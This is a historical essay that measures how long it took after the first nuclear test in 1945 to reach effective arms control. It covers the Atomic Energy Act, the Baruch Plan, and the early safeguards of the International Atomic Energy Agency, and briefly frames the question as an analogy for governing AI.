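# The delay between the first nuclear weapons and effective arms control, and what it implies for AI

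## What counts as an effective arms-control institution, and how the delay is measured

Nuclear arms control consists of restraints that rival states agree to place on the testing, spread, number or use of nuclear weapons, short of abolishing them. It came well after the weapons themselves. The United States exploded the first nuclear device on 16 July 1945 and destroyed two Japanese cities with nuclear bombs about three weeks later. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a direct communications link between their capitals (the hotline) until the summer of 1963, when they also agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, followed in 1968. The two superpowers first agreed to limit their own long-range missiles in 1972.

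That gap bears on a familiar argument about dangerous technologies, lately applied to artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is that societies can learn to manage a dangerous technology after it arrives, as they did with nuclear weapons. Those weapons alarmed many of the people who built them, yet no state has used one in war since August 1945, and governments worked out treaties, inspections and habits of consultation along the way. The argument is weakest on the years in between. If nuclear war was never likely, the slow start did little harm. If it was fairly likely, the good outcome was partly luck, and a wait that long might not be safe with another technology. Judging the argument therefore requires estimates of how long the wait lasted and how high the risk was per year. The length ranges from one year to several decades depending on what counts as management, so looking up dates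 is not enough to settle it.

### The weapons and how fast they multiplied

The bombs of 1945 were fission weapons, which release energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms in a fast chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. A hydrogen (or thermonuclear) bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, and designers can make it much more powerful. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with a yield of about 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Vaynman and Williams (2005) also estimate that the step from fission to hydrogen bombs increased yields about 1,000 times, and say that both the United States and the Soviet Union had taken it by 1953. This overstates Soviet progress, because the device the Soviet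 Union tested in August 1953 yielded about 400 kilotons, and its tests did not reach the megaton range until November 1955.

In 1945 a propeller-driven B-29 carried a single bomb. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, counts more than 40 types of aircraft that the American military later used to carry nuclear weapons, and an even wider range of missiles. Strategic arms, the long-range bombers and missiles able to strike a rival's homeland, mattered most for the danger of all-out war. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour and can't be recalled, whereas a bomber takes hours and its crew can turn back. According to Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*, the United States kept about two-thirds of its operational strategic forces on alert during the Cold War, with missiles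 ready to fire in minutes and bombers ready to take off in about fifteen minutes.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Britain followed in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964.

Strategists soon settled on deterrence as the main purpose of these weapons. A state that can hit back after a nuclear attack gives its rivals a strong reason not to attack. Deterrence is mutual when both sides have that ability, because neither gains by striking first. But the theory did not specify a maximum number of weapons. Norris recalls that Lieutenant General James Gavin told a congressional committee in 1956 and 1957 that the US Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, and that the head of Strategic Air Command, General Thomas Power, wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Norris considers all such figures arbitrary,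 including those the services reached.

The American stockpile held 2 warheads in 1945, 299 in 1950, 25,540 in 1962 and 26,516 in 1972. The first two totals come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a fact sheet from the 1990s, and the later two from the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet totals for the same years were 0, 5, 3,322 and 14,478. These are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reprinted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. They are less certain than they look, because Moscow published almost nothing about its forces during the Cold War. Even for the Russian stockpile at the time of writing, Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, relied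 on officials' remarks and American assessments. The broad pattern is still reliable, with the American lead shrinking from nearly eight to one in 1962 to less than two to one in 1972.

Nearly all of the growth in the American stockpile came before the two powers signed any significant agreement, while most of the Soviet growth came later. In 1963, the year of the hotline and the test ban, the United States already had 28,133 warheads, 90 percent of its 1967 peak. The Soviet Union had about 4,200, less than a tenth of its eventual size.

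Counting warheads also hides a change in the opposite direction, a fall in total explosive yield. The two American weapons of 1945 had a combined yield of 0.04 megatons, and the 1960 stockpile had 20,491 megatons, about half a million times as much. By 1972 the total had fallen by more than half, to about 8,500 megatons, as smaller warheads replaced very large bombs. No treaty required that reduction, so a fall in some measure of nuclear danger is not by itself evidence that an institution caused it.

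### Agreed, in force, operating, constraining

A law, agency or treaty can exist in four senses, and people who disagree about when arms control began often have different senses in mind.

An arms-control institution is agreed once governments have signed it or, for a domestic law, once the legislature and head of state have enacted it. It is in force once it legally binds the parties, which for a treaty usually means after a set number of ratifications. It is operating once people and equipment are doing the work it calls for, such as when inspectors visit plants or a teleprinter line carries messages. It is constraining once it changes what states do, so that somebody builds, tests or deploys less than they otherwise would have, or does so differently. For the argument about manageable technologies, an effective institution is one that constrains.

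The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how far apart these can be. States began signing it on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970. Inspections under it required separate agreements between its members and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the first of which took effect in the early 1970s. Cameron (2020) points out in *What History Can Teach* that West Germany, whose possible nuclear ambitions had worried Moscow since the 1950s, did not ratify the treaty until 1975. France and China did not join until 1992. Measured from the first nuclear test, the delay is therefore 23 years for an agreed treaty, nearly 30 for one that bound the country at the center of the problem, and about 47 for one that included all five of the early nuclear powers.

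Institutions also do not always pass through the stages in order. The nuclear powers halted their tests in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The halt constrained them from the start, but it lasted less than three years. By contrast, the Antarctic Treaty, agreed in December 1959 and in force from 1961, banned nuclear explosions on a continent where no state had a test site, so it did not oblige anyone to give up a planned test.

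Constraint is the hardest stage to date because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The Interim Agreement of 1972, for example, froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. In *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order*, an essay in Miller and Arbatov's *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* (2021), Steven Miller reports the common view that arms control "codified rather than caused" the leveling off of the competition, but adds that deployments might well have grown further without it. Warhead totals are consistent with both views. American numbers peaked in 1967, five years before the agreement, which favors the common view. Soviet numbers kept rising after it, to an estimated 45,000 in 1986, but the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so it may have held down the number of launchers and very little else.

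The 1963 test ban is easier to judge, because a nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide. American and Soviet testing moved underground that year and stayed there. France and China had not signed, and according to Kristensen, China conducted the last atmospheric test in 1980. The treaty constrained its main parties within months, but atmospheric testing continued elsewhere for another 17 years.

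### The delays

The table gives the institutional delay, the time from the first nuclear test to each step. It dates each step by signature or entry into force wherever possible, because those stages have exact dates.

| Institution | What it did | Date counted | Stage on that date | Years since 16 July 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Placed the American nuclear program under a civilian commission | 1 August 1946 | Agreed (domestic law) | 1.0 |
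| International Atomic Energy Agency | Promoted civilian nuclear energy and inspected against its military use | 29 July 1957 | In force | 12.0 |
| Test moratorium | Suspended American, British and Soviet tests | 31 October 1958 | Constraining, without a treaty | 13.3 |
| Hotline agreement | Linked Washington and Moscow directly | 20 June 1963 | Agreed | 17.9 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 5 August 1963 | Agreed | 18.1 |
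| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Barred further states from acquiring nuclear weapons | 1 July 1968 | Agreed | 23.0 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | As above | 5 March 1970 | In force | 24.6 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement and ABM Treaty | Froze missile launchers; restricted defenses against missiles | 26 May 1972 | Agreed | 26.9 |

SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and ABM for anti-ballistic missile, a weapon designed to destroy incoming missiles. The table includes the Atomic Energy Act because it was the first law to govern the technology, although it restrained no rival and so falls outside the definition of arms control. The moratorium's start date is the American one. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November 1958, but this difference is too small to change the figure.

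Choosing between signature and entry into force makes little difference to most of these numbers. The test ban entered into force about two months after signature, the 1972 agreements a little over four months after, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the slowest, 20 months after. The choice of institution matters much more. The delay is 18 years if effective management means a working channel between the rivals and a first joint restraint on the weapons, but 27 years if it means limits on the arsenals themselves. Because most of the dates record signatures, they also tend to fall before the constraints took effect, with the moratorium as the main exception.

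July 1945 is the better starting point for measuring how long the world lived with nuclear weapons before it had means of managing them, because the weapons existed and killed people that year. For judging how quickly two hostile governments can reach terms, it is probably fairer to count from the first Soviet test in August 1949, since arms control needs at least two armed rivals and until then there was only one nuclear power. Using the later date takes about four years off each delay, which leaves roughly 14 years to the hotline and the test ban and just under 23 to SALT I.

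Some writers date the start of management later than the first treaties. Miller calls the period from 1945 to 1970 "unmanaged competition", with almost no serious dialogue between the powers, few norms, and no significant limits on what they built except budgets and technology. In his account, mutual deterrence moderated the rivalry, and it grew out of each side arming itself, without any agreement. Deterrence may have prevented a war, but it was not an institution in the sense used here, so it has no row in the table.

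Cameron, a historian, reads the same years differently. He treats the 1963 test ban as part of a wider settlement in which the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone and West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons. On that view, the powers were already managing the dispute most likely to start a war, even as they kept arming. The stockpile figures support Miller on the weapons themselves, since the Soviet total more than tripled between 1963 and 1972, but they do not show whether war over Berlin had become less likely. If Cameron is right that it had, the 18-year delay is the relevant one for the risk of war, and the 27-year delay measures only how long the arsenals grew without agreed limits.

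## 1946: civilian control at home and failure at the United Nations

The shortest delay in the table is one year, for a domestic American law. By August 1946 Congress had settled who would control atomic energy inside the United States. A parallel effort to place atomic energy under an international body had, for practical purposes, failed by the end of that year, and it is not in the table because it produced no agreement. Both efforts began within months of Hiroshima and involved many of the same people.

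### The fight over civilian control

War Department lawyers drafted a bill with the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up in May 1945 to advise on the bomb. On 3 October 1945, President Harry Truman urged Congress to pass it. The May-Johnson bill, named after its House and Senate sponsors, would have created a commission with a powerful administrator, who could in some circumstances be a military officer. According to the U.S. government history *The Manhattan Project*, it also set penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security breaches. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, testified for the bill, as did the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant.

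Several senior physicists found the bill acceptable, including Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Most of the opposition came from less famous scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They had tolerated military control during the war but expected to publish freely and talk to foreign colleagues again afterward. They were also angry that the House committee had allowed only one day of hearings. In the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz describes how Leo Szilard and other physicists went to Washington, founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists with a small office and one secretary, and won allies from the League of Women Voters to the Farm Bureau. The committee added a second day of hearings, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

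Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. It provided for full-time civilian commissioners and gave them custody of the weapons. Groves objected to both provisions and thought the security rules too weak. In February 1946 the press reported Soviet spying in Canada and the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the early attempts to govern the bomb, find that public opinion then shifted in favour of a strong military role and that Truman followed. The Senate appeased some of the military opposition by adding a Military Liaison Committee, which could appeal against the commissioners' decisions to the service secretaries and through them to the president. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

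### What the Atomic Energy Commission controlled

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five commissioners, ownership of all fissionable material, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The AEC also came to own every plant able to make enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Act required the president to transfer the existing bombs, bomb parts and technical files to the AEC. Private firms could operate AEC plants under contract, and anyone who wanted to trade in mined uranium or thorium needed a license. The president kept the largest decisions, setting each year how much fissionable material the AEC would produce and whether it could continue making weapons. The AEC took over from the Army on 1 January 1947, only five months after the law was enacted.

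The civilian commissioners had ownership of the bombs but no authority to decide to use them. In President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the historian Alex Wellerstein separates custody, or physical possession of the weapons, from the authority to order their use. The Act contains nothing about using nuclear weapons, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the president's power to launch them. Its provision allowing the president to direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces is about custody.

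The distinction mattered because separate custody was a physical barrier. While Truman was president, the AEC held almost the entire stockpile, so a commander who wanted to use a bomb without permission would first have had to get it from a civilian agency. From Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military acquired custody of nearly every weapon. Bombers on alert could hardly have waited for a civilian agency to deliver their weapons. The military still needed the president's authority to use them, given directly or delegated in advance, but the Act's effect on who held the weapons faded as the arsenal grew.

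### Secrecy and the break with Britain

The scientists did worse on secrecy than on civilian control. The Act classed as "restricted data" all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from it, unless the AEC decided that publication was safe. A classification history hosted by FAS, which grew out of the scientists' own federation, describes the Act as the first American statute to set up a program for restricting information. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Hinnershitz credits the scientists with getting the restrictions on sharing knowledge relaxed. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's maximum penalty, which was far harsher than the one they had protested against in the May-Johnson bill. Wellerstein's account, in which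 late changes to the bill defeated some of their goals, fits the text better.

The same section barred any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection meant to detect the diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons. None existed, so the rule blocked cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park during the war that their countries would keep cooperating, but few American officials knew about the agreement. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Roosevelt's copy was lost among his papers after he died, and American officials were puzzled when the British brought it up. Zaidi and Dafoe write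 that Truman ignored the commitment once he learned of it.

Britain went on to build its own bomb. The Act was probably not the main reason, because the British had restarted their program soon after Hiroshima, but it made them repeat work they had already helped to do. The rules did little to slow the Soviet Union, which had received Manhattan Project secrets from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, before the Act was passed. Congress began to loosen the ban with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the AEC to share some restricted data with other nations under certain conditions.

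The drafters did leave room for international control by providing that if the United States joined a treaty that conflicted with the Act, the treaty would prevail. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, argues that the law may have sent foreign governments mixed signals. Civilian control and the treaty clause suggested that Washington was serious about giving up the bomb, but the secrecy rules suggested that it meant to keep its monopoly.

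### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

Some people began thinking about international control before the bomb existed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August to argue that only an early approach to the Soviet Union could prevent an arms race. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. In September 1944, Bush and Conant warned Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years, and they proposed free exchange of scientific information and international inspection. But the project's secrecy kept the discussion small, and most of the serious work came after August 1945.

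Diplomacy then moved quickly. The United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy in November 1945, the Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. The Commission had twelve members and, at Soviet insistence, answered on security matters to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto substantive decisions.

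To prepare an American position, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson's committee turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority. Oppenheimer taught the other members the physics and did much of the drafting. The board produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report argued that a simple treaty outlawing atomic weapons was unrealistic and that adding inspectors would not make it workable. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to watch plants run by national governments and work out what those governments intended.

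The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments and giving it to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries and plants that made fissionable material. Countries could do safer work, such as running power reactors, under license. This would have made inspection much simpler. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, and an inspector who found one would not need to prove what it was for.

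The consultants also planned for the possibility that the arrangement would collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other countries would still have plants on theirs. At most, the scheme could offer warning time, and perhaps not much. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the speech that introduced the American proposal to the UN commission, estimated that a country could make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

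The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel, making it useless in a bomb, by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element that is very hard to separate out. This was the report's weakest technical assumption. The consultants conceded that a country could reverse the process with a large enough effort, and other scientists criticized the idea soon after publication. The report was also vague about the transition. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of a series of stages, and the report set no date for it to stop making them.

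### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to simply deliver other people's plan. The version he presented on 14 June 1946 kept an international authority with control over dangerous activities but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added swift and certain penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could block, telling the commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

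The veto clause dominated the debate that followed, though several prominent Americans thought it worthless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was war, which other countries could wage without a Security Council vote. The Soviet government saw the clause as a threat to its only protection in an organization where the United States could usually count on a majority.

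Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees would handle compliance and the exchange of information under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, a news report from the end of July, reports that Gromyko later accepted that the Security Council might impose sanctions, but called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated.

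The order of the steps was probably a harder problem than the veto. The American plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to disclose its deposits while the United States kept making bombs and could still pull out. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace complained that Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its technical progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's proposal would have shifted the risk to the United States, which would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The U.S. Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and American planners were counting on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army.

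Stalin's papers show that the Soviet position softened somewhat later that year. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal from Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The concession was limited because these bodies would have operated within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Stalin had also ordered a crash program in August 1945 to build a Soviet bomb, and that work continued throughout the talks.

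On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Talks continued, but the commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the UN suspended them in November 1949.

By then the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, on 29 August 1949. Groves had usually predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years. They succeeded four years and six weeks after the first American test, close to what Bush and Conant had expected in 1944.

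### Whether a different offer could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had so many causes that removing one would not have prevented it. Stalin wanted his own bomb. Many American officials supported international control only weakly, since they expected the monopoly to last and valued the leverage it gave them. The two governments were also quarreling over Eastern Europe, Germany and Iran.

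These disputes reflected a conflict between transparency and security. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where the Soviet nuclear plants were, and so where to bomb them. The Soviets had some reason to fear this, since several American generals favored a preventive attack while the United States had a nuclear monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better-informed and better-organized policymaking would probably have failed too.

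The best evidence against them is two openings that the United States did not pursue. Wu describes a Soviet amendment of 1947 that would have let the control authority decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". American negotiators could have asked which cases the Soviets had in mind, which would have moved the argument from the Security Council's veto to the less sensitive matter of the authority's own rules. Wu blames Baruch's inflexibility, but Baruch had resigned in January 1947, so by then the inflexibility was American policy and not just his own. Wu also reports the historian Joseph Lieberman's hypothesis that the Soviet Union might have accepted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognized a Soviet sphere of influence in Eastern Europe.

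Either move might have produced a better negotiation, and perhaps some limited form of inspection, but it is much less likely that either would have persuaded Stalin to stop building a bomb. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. He was not a neutral witness, but the timing supports him, since the Soviet crash program began ten months before Baruch spoke. Wu takes the missed openings seriously but still concludes that a workable agreement required greater concessions than governments normally made.

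The word "overdetermined" may nonetheless be a little too strong. Zaidi and Dafoe list Stalin's death in the fall of 1945 among the changes that could have produced a different outcome, and one historian thinks it might have brought more accommodating successors to power. If one man's death could have changed the outcome, the structural obstacles were not decisive by themselves. Their evidence also concerns comprehensive control, under which both powers would have given up the bomb. We can learn little from it about modest steps such as a limit on testing, because the negotiators of 1946 were arguing over whole systems of control.

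The two campaigns also competed for the same people. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into securing civilian control at home than into analyzing the plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think the domestic fight also made international control more partisan, with conservatives siding with the military on both questions.

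A lack of early attention does not explain why the United States and the Soviet Union took so long to agree on arms control, though more attention from the scientists might have improved the American proposal. Bohr raised the problem more than a year before the first test, and eleven months after the test the United States formally offered to give up its bombs. That offer was more radical than anything the two powers later agreed to. They did not halt their tests until 1958 or sign a treaty restricting them until 1963, and the international agency that began work in 1957 inspected civilian plants instead of owning them. Congress could act within a year partly because it did not need a rival's agreement, and partly because the Act did not require the United States to give up anything. The AEC mainly made bombs, and the American stockpile grew from 13 at the end of 1947 to 299 in 1950.

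## 1953–1962: Atoms for Peace and the International Atomic Energy Agency

After the failure of 1946, the next major American proposal was much less ambitious. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations General Assembly, proposing an international agency that would collect nuclear material from the armed powers and distribute it for civilian use. The agency would not own the world's mines and reactors, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed, and no country would have to disarm first. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which still inspects civilian nuclear plants and is cited by some people as a model for governing AI. The IAEA carried out its first safeguards inspection about five years after its founding.

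### A bank for bomb material

The speech grew out of a panel led by Robert Oppenheimer, which had urged the government to be frank with Americans about the arms race. David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes how Eisenhower's speechwriter tried to turn this advice into a speech, but the drafts described little except atomic catastrophe. The Soviet test of August 1953, which American officials took for a true hydrogen bomb, made the outlook gloomier. In September Eisenhower came up with a more hopeful idea, a common pool of fissionable material.

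The pool would work like a bank. The nuclear powers would each deposit uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles, and the agency would store it, guard it and allocate it to civilian users. Deposited material could not be used in bombs, so if the deposits grew large enough, neither side would have enough left to destroy the other in a surprise attack. Eisenhower presented this as a way to avoid the dispute over inspection that had defeated the Baruch Plan, because the powers could start depositing material without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system.

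But a deposit shrinks an arsenal only if it exceeds the depositor's production, and both powers were producing quickly. The United States eventually pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 and Britain 20. Fifty kilograms is roughly the amount in the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet offer was of low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. By Fischer's figures, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700 during Eisenhower's presidency, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. He calls the bank a "technical fix" that could not work until both governments had decided to reduce their arsenals, which they did only decades later.

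### Moscow joins and India objects

The Soviet government at first dismissed the plan and insisted on an immediate ban on nuclear weapons. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov also objected that spreading nuclear technology would spread the material for bombs. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, doubted this until his adviser Gerard Smith explained that Molotov was right. Smith recalled that when the Soviets asked how the Americans planned to prevent it, their best answer was that "ways could be found."

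The United States told the Soviet Union in May 1954 that it would go ahead regardless, and began drafting a statute with seven allies and uranium producers. With the Soviet Union absent, the Americans saw little point in putting their own nuclear material in a bank. In November they suggested that the agency might instead act as a clearing house that matched countries wanting nuclear material with countries willing to supply it. On 18 July 1955, the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks. Joining offered it political influence and contact with Western scientists, and kept it from leaving the rules, and much of the world's civilian nuclear trade, to the United States.

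Early in 1956 the drafting group expanded to twelve countries, including India, which became the leading critic of inspection. Its delegation wanted to put off the subject until the agency was running and then settle it case by case. India particularly opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in a research reactor called CIRUS. It objected that countries with their own uranium could avoid these safeguards. It also opposed applying safeguards to plutonium made from safeguarded fuel and to whatever that plutonium helped to produce. It argued that a country that accepted the agency's help even once would never be free of inspectors. The physicist Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear program, complained that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" would dominate the countries they helped.

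Like India, several other developing countries objected to the safeguards, which they compared to colonialism. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, also opposed controls on natural uranium. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) record earlier complaints from Burma, Indonesia and others that countries with uranium or nuclear expertise were writing the rules for everyone else. These complaints had some merit, because under the draft a country that took the agency's help would face inspection, and the countries with the most advanced programs did not need help.

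The United States, Britain and Canada defeated most of the attempts to weaken the safeguards, but India secured wording that limited the safeguards to those relevant to a particular project. On paper, inspectors would have "access at all times to all places and data" covered by an agreement. The agency's Board of Governors would report any violation it found to the Security Council, where the permanent members still had the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

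Eighty-two countries attended the conference that approved the statute, and seventy signed it on 26 October 1956. It entered into force on 29 July 1957. The agency's purposes were to promote atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance did not serve any military purpose. Members had to pay dues but did not have to accept inspectors. Thailand, apparently at American prompting, added a clause allowing any state to request safeguards on its own activities. Some delegates thought the clause naive because they believed no sensible government would volunteer for inspection, but it later provided a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

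### Four tasks and no inspectors

Fischer's 1987 article *Looking back* lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for the agency and concludes that by 1957 none of them was likely to be achieved soon. The chief task was to reverse the arms race by drawing down both powers' stocks and then freezing new production, but by 1957 it was clear that this would not work. The second was to distribute scarce nuclear material, especially for generating electricity, but competitive nuclear power was still years away and the material was no longer scarce. The third was to keep civilian material out of weapons, but the agency had no safeguards system and no material to safeguard. The last was to act as a clearing house for secret nuclear knowledge, but this had become mostly unnecessary in August 1955, when a United Nations conference in Geneva made most of that knowledge public. France even published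 its method of reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel.

The missing safeguards mattered most, because reactors were already spreading. Congress had loosened the secrecy rules of 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and by the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Many members of Congress preferred these direct deals because they let the United States choose the recipients and send its own inspectors. The Soviet Union made similar deals without inspections, requiring only a promise of peaceful use and the return of used fuel.

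Inside the agency, the Cold War made even routine business difficult. The Board met 84 times between October 1957 and June 1958, and it spent 25 of its early meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for a safeguards division. India, backed by the Soviet Union, proposed postponing the division, but the Board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6 on 27 June 1958. The next month, the agency appointed the Canadian physicist Roger Smith as the division's first member and director. In *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, Davenport (2022) writes that the agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding.

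In November 1958 the United States itself seriously weakened the agency by agreeing to supply the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), made up of France, West Germany and four neighbors, and to let EURATOM inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, the agency's American director general, protested to Eisenhower. But the president and the State Department cared more about tying West Germany to a united Western Europe, and EURATOM already had a working safeguards system. Fischer thinks the worst effect was on the Soviet Union. The agency's inspectors would now have no access to West Germany, the country the Soviets distrusted most, so they had little reason to help build an inspection system.

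Canada in effect donated natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor, partly to force the Board to act on safeguards. In January 1959 the Board approved rules for that reactor alone. Negotiating new rules for every shipment was impractical, so the staff began drafting general ones. The Board adopted them on 31 January 1961, against Indian and Soviet opposition, but they covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts.

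### What an early inspection checked

The first inspection took place in 1962 at NORA, a research reactor at Kjeller in Norway. NORA was a "zero-power" reactor, which sustains a chain reaction so weak that it barely uses its fuel and produces almost no plutonium. The contracts in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Relating to a Project* (1961) show how closely the agency could follow material that it supplied. The United States leased 1,000 fuel elements to the agency, which leased them on to Norway. The agency could check their quantity and enrichment and, with Norway, test up to ten of them destructively. According to Fischer, the inspection itself verified the reactor's design. It was useful practice in a friendly country, at a reactor that would have been of very little use for building a bomb.

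The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) sets out the full procedure. Before inspections began, the government sent the agency the plant's design. The agency approved it if the plant would not serve a military purpose and inspectors could track the material inside. The two sides then agreed on what records the operator would keep. Operating records showed how the plant was running, and accounting records showed how much nuclear material it held, received and sent away. The government reported these figures regularly and had 48 hours to notify the agency if more material than normal went missing.

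On an initial visit to a plant, inspectors checked that the builders had followed the approved design, and they tested the instruments used to measure nuclear material. On later visits they audited the records against the government's reports, then counted, measured and sampled the material to see whether the amounts matched. To divert uranium undetected, an operator would have had to falsify the accounts and make the physical stock match them.

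The agency audited only the material and plants that a government had placed under safeguards, so it could not detect a secret plant somewhere else. The rules exempted small quantities, such as less than 200 grams of plutonium. They also exempted all mines and ore-processing plants, which the consultants of 1946 had wanted an international authority to run. Separate rules adopted in June 1961 weakened the access promised in the statute. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection, and governments could reject individual inspectors and choose the routes inspectors took into the country.

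In 1962 a committee of the U.S. Congress was still asking whether the agency should have a major role in safeguards. The answer became clearer in June 1963, when the Soviet delegate surprised the Board by supporting stronger rules and declaring that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. The French official Bertrand Goldschmidt attributed this change to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis. Fischer accepts that the thaw may have helped, as may Moscow's regret over aiding China's bomb program, but he has no doubt that the underlying cause was concern about West Germany. That is plausible, because stronger agency safeguards were the most likely way to get international inspectors into West German plants, even though EURATOM was still an obstacle.

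With both superpowers in favor, the work went faster. The Board extended the 1961 rules to large reactors in early 1964, and in 1965 it unanimously approved a simpler system for reactors of every size. By June 1964 the agency had agreements covering 36 reactors in 11 countries. The United States also began to require agency inspection in new and renewed supply agreements, except those with EURATOM. Most of its partners objected but gave in because they still depended on American supplies.

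The 12-year delay listed for the IAEA in the earlier table therefore runs from the first nuclear test to the date the agency's statute took effect. It took about 17 years from the test to get an operating inspectorate, and nearly 19 to get a system that could cover large power reactors. It is harder to say when the agency began to constrain anyone. It did not slow the superpowers' arms race, and its early inspections covered too few plants for a clean record to prove much.

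### Did the program spread the bomb?

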